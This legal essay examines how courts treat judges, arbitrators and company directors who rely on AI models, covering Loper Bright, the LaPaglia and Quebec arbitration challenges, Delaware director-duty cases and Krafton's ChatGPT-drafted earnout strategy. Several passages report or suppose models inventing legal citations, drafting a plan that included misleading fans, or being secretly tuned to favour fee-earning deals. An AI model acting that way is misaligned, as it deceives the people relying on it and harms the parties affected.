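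*Loper Bright* creates a further difficulty because a model may have learned an agency's reading of a statute. Suppose a statute lets a wildlife agency license the "harvesting" of oysters, and the agency has said for 30 years that harvesting includes moving live oysters from one bed to another. Its manuals, the trade press and old court decisions that deferred to it all use the word that way. A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning may get the agency's definition back, with no sign of where it came from. The judge would then be deferring to the agency without knowing it. An oyster farmer could point this out only if the judge disclosed the question put to the model and its answer.

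Newsom published his prompts and explained his method, so anyone could criticise them. A judge who consults a model privately gives the losing party no such chance. In *Morgan* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down an order because the market agencies had never seen the findings the government's staff had written against them. Unlike the staff in *Morgan*, a model isn't an opponent in the case, and judges may look up a word without telling anyone. But if the model's answer is likely to matter, the judge could ask both sides to comment on it before ruling.

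*Loper Bright* applies directly only to agencies' readings of statutes, and Newsom's cases concerned an insurance policy and sentencing guidelines. His approach is easiest to defend when the judge treats the model's answer as evidence to weigh and explain, and when the ruling would make sense without it.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom people choose by contract to settle a dispute instead of a court. Their power comes from that agreement, so a party can object that it agreed to a decision by a particular person and no one else. John LaPaglia raised this objection after losing an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online games store Steam.

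According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered Whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award for Valve 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April 2025, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set it aside, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts set aside an award if arbitrators exceed their powers or refuse to hear important evidence. LaPaglia also complained that the arbitrator had combined his case with others without consent and, according to the *Petition* (2025), had refused to admit an expert report.

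The evidence of AI use was thin. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing, and had told the parties he wanted to finish quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos coming up. The award also contained claims about the games industry that neither side had made, including one about the race for the Chinese market. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog that quoted the petition, a law clerk on LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph about the game platform Roblox looked like AI writing, and ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward and repetitive phrasing suggested AI.

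That last item is almost worthless as evidence, since people also write awkward paragraphs and ChatGPT can't reliably tell the difference. The facts from outside the case are more serious, whoever supplied them, because LaPaglia had no chance to answer them. But an arbitrator who plays games could have remembered them without a chatbot. LaPaglia did not have the chat records, which would have been the best evidence.

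Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without reaching the question. The court lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no issue of federal law and the amount at stake was below $75,000. LaPaglia's underlying case was about competition law, but that didn't give the court jurisdiction. Since a 2022 Supreme Court decision, a federal court asked to set aside an award can't base its jurisdiction on the federal claims in the underlying dispute.

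If a court does reach the question, the party defending the award will cite *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), where the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator who even arguably interpreted the parties' contract has not exceeded their powers, however bad the interpretation. A petitioner could answer that this rule assumes the arbitrator made the interpretation. The first *Morgan* decision limited deference to officials' findings in much the same way. The argument is good, but the petitioner would have to prove that the arbitrator adopted a chatbot's decision, and bad reasoning alone would not be enough.

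### The Quebec award

A Canadian court had better evidence in 2026. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in care in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for keeping places available for 23 months without payment. The centre's agreement gave it 90 days to file a formal complaint, but its association filed one nearly three years late, so the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim.

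Osman and the association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Justice Martin Sheehan did so on 22 April in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Jeanniot had cited an article that nobody could find and four decisions that did not exist. At least three of the decisions had reference numbers that belonged to unrelated cases. These were the only legal authorities in the award outside his summaries of the parties' arguments.

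Sheehan rejected the argument that the result itself was unlawful. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days, so an arbitrator could lawfully enforce a short deadline. Judges in Quebec can't annul an award just because its reasoning is wrong, but they can annul it if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan held that this procedure required the arbitrator whom the parties had chosen to make the decision.

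Sheehan based the ban on delegation partly on the purpose of written reasons. The Court of Appeal had observed that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong. An arbitrator who leaves the writing to a model misses that chance to catch a mistake. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects their opinions alone. Sheehan allowed research assistants, clerks and help with translation, as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the reasons.

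The health authority argued that only an expert could show that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities. He concluded from the invented citations that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated" his role of reviewing the result. The health authority also cited the Canadian visa cases about Chinook, but Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

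Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the Quebec ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI. The Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may find the ruling useful. Administrative Law Matters, a Canadian legal blog, calls the arbitrator's use of ChatGPT a basic problem of subdelegation, because the parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT.

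Sheehan's inference is open to question. The invented citations show that Jeanniot did not check his sources, but he may still have decided the case himself. He might have read the 90-day clause, seen that the complaint was years late, decided the case in five minutes, and then asked a chatbot for supporting authorities. Padilla did something similar, and his ruling stood.

The two rulings can be reconciled by looking at what remains of each decision without the AI's contribution. Padilla's judgment still had a constitutional rule, a precedent and a conclusion about the boy. Jeanniot's award still had a contract clause and a late complaint, but no authority for his answer to the main legal argument, that the law does not let contracts shorten the time for suing. Sheehan thought an arbitrator who had looked up the cases might have changed his mind, and an arbitrator in another dispute over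 the same question had reached a different result.

This test also explains the limits Sheehan set. He said minor AI use, or a false citation on a small point, might not justify annulling an award. On an ordinary appeal, where a judge can examine whether the result is right, a correct decision might stand even if the decision-maker had broken the procedure. Osman did not win its money, because Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, who may well enforce the deadline again.

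The test works less well with newer tools that search legal databases and cite real cases. If Jeanniot's chatbot had found the Court of Appeal's decision on the 120-day notice, the award would have looked sound, and the parties would probably never have learned how he wrote it. A losing party might also invoke the duty of secrecy, because typing a confidential file into a commercial chatbot could breach it even if the arbitrator checked every word of the answer. But the party would still need to find out, and the same secrecy makes an arbitrator's notes and drafts hard to obtain.

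Parties to an arbitration can agree beforehand on how the arbitrator may use AI. Their contract can forbid AI drafting, require the arbitrator to disclose it, or accept a decision that a model writes and a person reviews. The American Arbitration Association began offering decisions of this last kind in late 2025 for some construction disputes decided on documents alone. A party that signs such a clause can't easily complain that a model did the work, just as a litigant who consents to a magistrate judge can't later insist on a district judge. It could still complain if the promised human reviewer never read the draft.

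## Company directors and executives: from Smith v. Van Gorkom to Krafton

A Quebec judge annulled an arbitrator's award because the parties had chosen him to decide and he had apparently left the work to a chatbot. Shareholders also choose company directors to decide for them, but courts are more lenient with directors than with arbitrators. The leading law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Delaware judges look mainly at how a board made a decision and rarely at whether the decision was good.

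### The board and its advisers

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The board of a large company mostly directs others. It hires and supervises the executives and approves major transactions. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so shareholders can't elect an AI model to the board.

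The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions. A judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision would help the company. Unless a shareholder who sues disproves one of these, the judge leaves the decision alone, even if it lost a lot of money. Judges defer because they have no special skill in business, and because directors who had to pay for every failed venture would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. The presumption that directors informed themselves fails only if they were grossly negligent, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

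Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence".

The business judgment rule resembles the presumption of regularity that American courts apply to officials. But directors have no protection from questioning like the one the 1941 *Morgan* ruling gives officials. Once a shareholder's suit gets past its early stages, lawyers can question each director under oath and read the board's emails. Courts therefore know far more about how boards use their advisers than about how agency heads use theirs.

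### Two hours at Trans Union

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company in Chicago, was close to retirement. He proposed to the investor Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had chosen the price himself. Nobody had calculated what Trans Union was worth, and his finance staff had worked out only whether its cash flow could repay the loans a buyer would need at $50 or $60 a share.

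Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for that Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. At the meeting he spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. Donald Romans, the finance chief, told them that his figures were not a valuation and that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. After two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it.

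In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held 3–2 that the directors had been grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company. The directors pointed out that the price was nearly 50 percent above the market price and that about 70 percent of the shares had voted for the sale. The majority answered that a premium over the market price doesn't show what a company is worth, and that nobody had told the shareholders how little the board knew. The dissenters thought the majority had underrated the directors, because the five from outside the company had 78 years of combined experience as chief executives and could perhaps judge a price quickly.

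The directors also claimed protection under section 141(e) because they had relied on Van Gorkom. The court accepted that a spoken presentation can count as a report, but it required "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom could not report on an agreement he hadn't read, and Romans had told the board that he hadn't valued the company. A few questions would have revealed that the $55 price was not based on any analysis. The ruling would also apply to a chief executive who got the number from a chatbot and couldn't say how the chatbot had arrived at it.

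### What exculpation changed

The case settled for $23.5 million, more than the directors' insurance covered, and it frightened boards. In 1986 Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most public companies adopted such a clause. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper personal benefit. Since 2022 charters have also been able to protect some senior officers, but only from claims shareholders bring for themselves, not from claims on the company's behalf.

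A board that repeated Trans Union's two-hour meeting today would therefore probably pay nothing, though a judge could still stop the sale before it went through. The board's advisers can also be liable. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages of about $76 million against the bank RBC, which had helped the directors of an ambulance company breach their duty of care while hiding its own conflicts of interest. The company's charter did not protect the bank. A software company might face a similar claim if it sold boards a valuation model and secretly tuned it to favour deals that earned the company a fee.

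Exculpation makes the difference between carelessness and bad faith much more important. Delaware courts treat a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities as bad faith, which no charter can excuse. A director who skims an AI summary of a merger agreement and misses a clause has been careless, and the charter protects him. A director who decides to vote for whatever the model recommends, without opening any documents, has arguably stopped trying to do his job, and a shareholder could call that bad faith. The shareholder would need evidence of the director's attitude as well as of what he read, and directors seldom put that attitude in writing.

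### Handing over the board's power

Trans Union's directors used their power badly. A board can also give its power away by contract, which Delaware judges treat as a violation of section 141(a). The test goes back to *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), in which the court refused to enforce an agreement that would have removed, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use "their own best judgment" on management.

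*Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows how much a board may still delegate. DSC Communications, a telecoms equipment maker, gave its chief executive, James Donald, an employment contract that made him responsible for general management. If he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave and collect a payment that a shareholder, C. L. Grimes, estimated at about $20 million. Grimes argued that the directors had abdicated because they could no longer afford to overrule Donald.

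The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that directors may not delegate the core duties of managing a company, but found that this board had not done so. It reasoned that an informed decision to delegate is "as much an exercise of business judgment as any other", and that most contracts limit what a board can do later. The directors could still overrule Donald, but they would have to pay to do so.

Grimes had a reasonable complaint, since a large enough payment can deter a board as effectively as a prohibition. The court accepted that a contract could cost so much that the directors had in practice given up their power. But a rule against every expensive contract would stop companies from hiring executives who want security.

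In 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, took a stricter view of a different contract. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed, before it went public in 2014, to get its founder's written approval for actions in 18 areas, including hiring a chief executive, setting the budget and paying dividends. Laster held that these terms violated section 141(a) because the board could do little without the founder's consent.

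Delaware's legislature overrode this approach within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company make such agreements with its current or prospective shareholders. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed Laster's decision because the shareholder had sued too late. It treated the terms as voidable rather than void from the start, which meant that any challenge had to be made in time.

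The new section covers agreements with shareholders, so a contract with a software supplier would still face the older test. If a chain of 200 grocery shops let a supplier's model set every price, and the directors approved this after a six-month trial, that would look like the informed delegation that *Grimes* allows, since section 141(a) lets a board direct others and the directors could end the arrangement. If the contract instead barred the company from changing any price for ten years, the board would have given up a large part of running a grocery business, and the supplier would hold something like the founder's veto at Moelis. Contracts that let the board leave for a fee fall between these two cases. A judge following *Grimes* would want to know how large the fee was compared with the company's profits, and whether the directors had considered it before they signed.

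### Whether a model is a "person"

Directors who rely on a model directly would also want the protection of section 141(e), but no Delaware court appears to have decided whether a model can be a "person" with "expert competence".

The section's wording counts against protecting reliance on AI. It protects reliance on an officer, an employee, a committee or another person "who has been selected", and Delaware's general definition of a person covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships, but not software. The section's purpose also counts against it. An accountant who signs a bad valuation can lose clients or a licence, and shareholders can sue the accountant. These risks, which a model does not face, are part of the reason a director may trust the accountant's report.

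Directors who want the wider reading can point out that the legislature required a board member to be a "natural person" but an expert only to be a "person". So the expert need not be human, and the company that supplies the model is certainly a person. If a valuation firm used its own model to write a report and delivered it under its own name, the directors would have a good claim to protection. The claim is much weaker if they relied on a general chatbot. Its supplier has expressed no opinion about any company's shares, and the terms of service usually warn customers not to treat the answers as professional advice, so a board could hardly say that it reasonably believed the supplier was offering expertise.

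Another possibility is the phrase about the company's records, which covers the figures that accounting software produces every day. But a record shows what the company owns, owes or has done, so a model's opinion on whether to sell the company is not a record, even if it is stored with the company's records.

The reading that best fits the section is that directors can rely on a model's output only through people who have checked it. An officer uses the model, tests the result and presents it, and the directors rely on the officer. Under *Van Gorkom*, a court can then look at whether the officer knew the basis for what she presented. Say a finance chief brings the board a model's valuation of $44 to $52 a share. If she has confirmed that the model used the right figure for the company's debt, has compared the result with two recent sales of similar companies and can explain the range, the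 directors have a report they can rely on. If she only pasted the question into a chatbot, she knows as little about the number as Van Gorkom knew about his. The directors can't tell which she did unless they ask her.

One objection is that the finance chief's approval may add little accuracy if the model values companies better than she does. But without redoing the valuation, she can notice that the model was using last year's accounts, or that nobody told it about a lawsuit. Human experts leave things out too. When Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, its board used a pay consultant, Graef Crystal. Ovitz left after 14 months with about $140 million, and Crystal later said he wished he had made a spreadsheet showing what the contract would cost if Disney fired Ovitz.

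In that dispute, which Disney's directors eventually won after a trial, the Delaware Supreme Court listed the ways in which a shareholder can defeat directors who claim to have relied on an expert. Some carry over easily to software. The shareholder can show that the directors didn't really rely on the advice, that the subject was outside the expert's competence, or that the company chose the expert carelessly. The shareholder can also show that the missing information was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised. For a model, careful selection would probably mean testing it on transactions whose outcome the company already knows.

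The dispute over the word "person" may matter less than it seems, because section 141(e) is a safe harbour and directors who fall outside it don't automatically lose. They can still rely on the business judgment rule, and a board that has studied a model's analysis is better informed than one with no analysis. Models may even raise the standard, because directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them. Trans Union's directors could say that a proper valuation would have taken longer than Pritzker's three days. If a competent analyst with a model can produce a first valuation in an afternoon, a board that approves a sale without a valuation has a weaker excuse.

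### Monitoring by software

Directors also have to watch what the company does between meetings. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court later settled that directors are liable if they completely failed to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Both are forms of bad faith, so exculpation doesn't protect them.

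Plaintiffs rarely meet this test, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholders' suit proceed after Blue Bell ice cream gave people listeria and three of them died. Managers had received positive test results, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and its minutes showed no discussion of the results.

An AI model could have read all of Blue Bell's laboratory results, and a board that installs one has clearly set up a system. It is harder to judge whether the directors then monitored it. A dairy company's model might read 3,000 test results a month and send the board one page each quarter. If the supplier updated the model and it stopped passing on positive results from one plant, people could fall ill while the board's page showed no problem. A shareholder who sued the directors would probably lose, since the test requires a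 conscious failure and these directors knew of none.

The shareholder would have a stronger case with proof that nobody had ever tested the model, or that an auditor had warned the board that the model missed contaminated batches. If the model's records showed that it had sent the directors 40 warnings and they had opened none, that would also be good evidence that they had stopped monitoring, even if they truly didn't know about the contamination. Laster held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers have a duty of oversight too, so whoever runs the model inside the company may be easier to sue than the board.

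### An earnout and a chatbot

The best-known case about an executive and an AI model did not involve any of these duties. In 2021, the South Korean video-game company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the earnout would reach its maximum at about $150 million in revenue. The contract gave the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, operational control of the studio as long as any one of them still worked there. Krafton could fire them only for causes listed in the contract.

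As Will found in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), trouble started in May 2025, when Krafton's finance staff projected that an early release of *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton's own analysis valued the whole studio at $93.5 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the studio's purchase and feared that he would look like a "pushover". He told a colleague that being a pushover as a director "would even amount to breach of fiduciary duty".

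Kim considered firing the three executives. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that a dismissal for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could bring a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights and access to its code, presenting the dispute to fans as one about quality, and preparing material for a legal defence.

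Krafton followed most of the strategy over the next month. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop where the studio sold its games. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. On 1 July it fired all three executives. Its only stated reason was that they intended to release the game too early.

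After the sellers' representative sued, Krafton dropped that reason and offered two others. It first argued that the founders had secretly half-retired. Will found that Krafton had known about this for months, partly because both founders had cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000 in Krafton's own payroll system. Krafton also argued that the three executives had copied tens of thousands of company files. Will thought this was wrong but not the "intentional act of dishonesty" that the contract required, because they were trying to protect the studio's work from the takeover and later returned the files.

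Will also held that a company can't replace its stated reason for firing someone with another that it already knew about. *Overton Park* similarly requires an agency to defend its decision on the record it had at the time, not on later explanations. The rule may become more useful as executives use chatbots, which can supply a new and plausible justification whenever the old one fails.

### The order to reinstate Gill

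Will ruled on 16 March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill but not the founders, since the contract kept the sellers in control as long as one of the three remained. Krafton had kept Gill out for 258 days, so Will extended the earnout period by the same length, from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026. The sellers kept an option to extend it by six more months.

Krafton had also replaced the studio's directors, and the new board had resolved that nobody could release the game without its vote. Will accepted that the board could pass this resolution, and she refused to restore the executives to the board, because Krafton, as sole shareholder, could choose the directors. But she declared the resolution ineffective where it interfered with Gill's contractual control, and barred Krafton from using the board to get around that control. The order leaves the studio's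 directors with less say over their main product than DSC's board had over Donald, whom it could overrule at a price. Will's opinion does not discuss whether a contract can take that much authority from a board. The question is less pressing here because the studio's only shareholder had agreed to the contract.

Krafton disagreed with the ruling and was weighing its options, according to Reuters (Hals, *US court rules against S Korean gaming company and its AI-hatched takeover*). There seems to have been no appeal. A second phase of the case, on whether Krafton had acted mainly to deprive the sellers of the earnout and owed them damages, never reached judgment. On 1 July, Krafton announced that the parties had agreed to withdraw the suit but did not disclose the terms, according to a Korean news report (문, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, 2026). Zwiezen reported in *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal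 Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (2026) that Gill was leaving the studio voluntarily.

### A remark that is not in the opinion

Commentators have drawn a broad lesson about AI from the ruling. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026, in *Fortune*) says Will noted that executives must exercise independent human judgment and not outsource good-faith decisions to an AI. Her opinion contains no such passage, so lawyers who quote the statement as Delaware law are relying on a journalist's paraphrase.

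Such a remark could not have been a holding anyway, because the sellers sued for breach of contract and the court decided the case on that claim. Krafton would also have lost if Kim had drawn up the plan by himself. No Krafton shareholder accused Kim of breaching a duty to the company, and since Krafton is South Korean, a court would normally judge that accusation under Korean law. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, also concludes that the opinion sets no new legal standard for using AI.

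Krafton argued that the contract's good-faith clause should hold the founders to a fiduciary standard, and that Cleveland had failed to meet it by working about four hours a week on a film. Will found that the two founders had "abdicated the game development duties" they once held. But they had done so openly, and the contract didn't require them to keep their old jobs, so Krafton had no right to take over.

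Kim didn't abdicate to ChatGPT either. He rejected its first answer because he didn't like it, and used the next ones to pursue a goal he already had. DOGE's staff treated ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants in much the same way. *How a chatbot broke up a corporate marriage*, a comment by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, argues that an executive who replaces lawyers with a chatbot loses the human judgment to reject a bad strategy. This argument has some merit, since Park told Kim about the risks and ChatGPT wrote him a plan for going ahead. But people at Krafton went along with the strategy too. Its legal department drafted a letter of demands to the founders, and its head of strategy told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover".

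ChatGPT served mainly as a source of evidence in the lawsuit. The strategy document let Will match Krafton's actions to a plan written before the dismissals. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of his chats, including the one in which ChatGPT told him the earnout would be hard to cancel. Will knew about that chat because Kim had complained to Park in a message that survived. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's prompts may lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer.

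If Krafton had been a Delaware company, a shareholder might have sued Kim over the cost of the affair. Kim would have had a fair defence on the duty of care, because he knew the projections and the contract terms and had heard Park's warning, which made him much better informed than Trans Union's directors. The shareholder would have had a stronger argument about Kim's motive. The business judgment rule presumes that a director is trying to help the company, and Kim's fear of looking like a pushover was partly about himself.

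### Directors who must read for themselves

Australian law comes closer to the rule that *Fortune* attributed to Will. Its Corporations Act presumes a director's reliance on an employee or expert to be reasonable only if the director relied in good faith and after making "an independent assessment" of the information. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia showed what this can require of directors.

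Centro, a shopping centre group, published accounts for 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. A sister company's accounts had a similar error of about A$500 million. Centro's accounts also left out guarantees worth US$1.75 billion that it had given after the end of the financial year. The directors had relied on finance staff and the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, who had all missed the errors. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, sued the directors.

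Justice Middleton held that every director must read the accounts, understand them and consider whether they match what the director already knows about the company. These directors knew that large debts were falling due soon, and Middleton thought they did not need to be accountants to notice the problem. They also complained about the volume of paper, and he answered that a board can control how much information it receives and in what form. The penalties were mild. He fined the chief executive A$30,000, banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years, and only declared that the other directors had broken the law.

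A Delaware court would probably have protected Centro's non-executive directors because they relied in good faith on auditors they reasonably trusted. The Australian rule is stricter because the law requires directors to approve the accounts personally. A director who read only a model's two-page summary of the accounts would breach that duty, even if the summary were accurate. The rule still allows many uses of AI. For example, a model that compared Centro's loan agreements with its balance sheet might well have found the misclassified debts, and a director could then have checked that finding against the accounts.

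Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, limited board members' reliance on legal advice in its *ISION* ruling of September 2011. An internet company, Ision, had issued new shares unlawfully, and its insolvency administrator sued members of its boards, who said they had relied on lawyers. The court held that board members can rely on legal advice only if they gave the adviser a full account of the company's situation, the adviser was independent and qualified for the question, and they carefully checked that the answer was plausible. In 2015 it explained that they need not redo the legal analysis for this check, but must see whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account and answered, without contradiction, the questions that would occur to someone who isn't a lawyer.

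A director could do most of that with a model's answer, and could ask follow-up questions more easily than with a law firm. Independence is harder to establish. A lawyer in private practice can tell a client that he is asking the wrong question, but a model tends to work within the question it receives, and Kim had asked for a strategy to use if the negotiations failed. Under the German test he would also have to show that ChatGPT had the full contract and all the relevant facts when it gave its advice. Board members in Germany generally have to prove that they took proper care, and Kim had deleted some of the chats that could have shown what he told ChatGPT.
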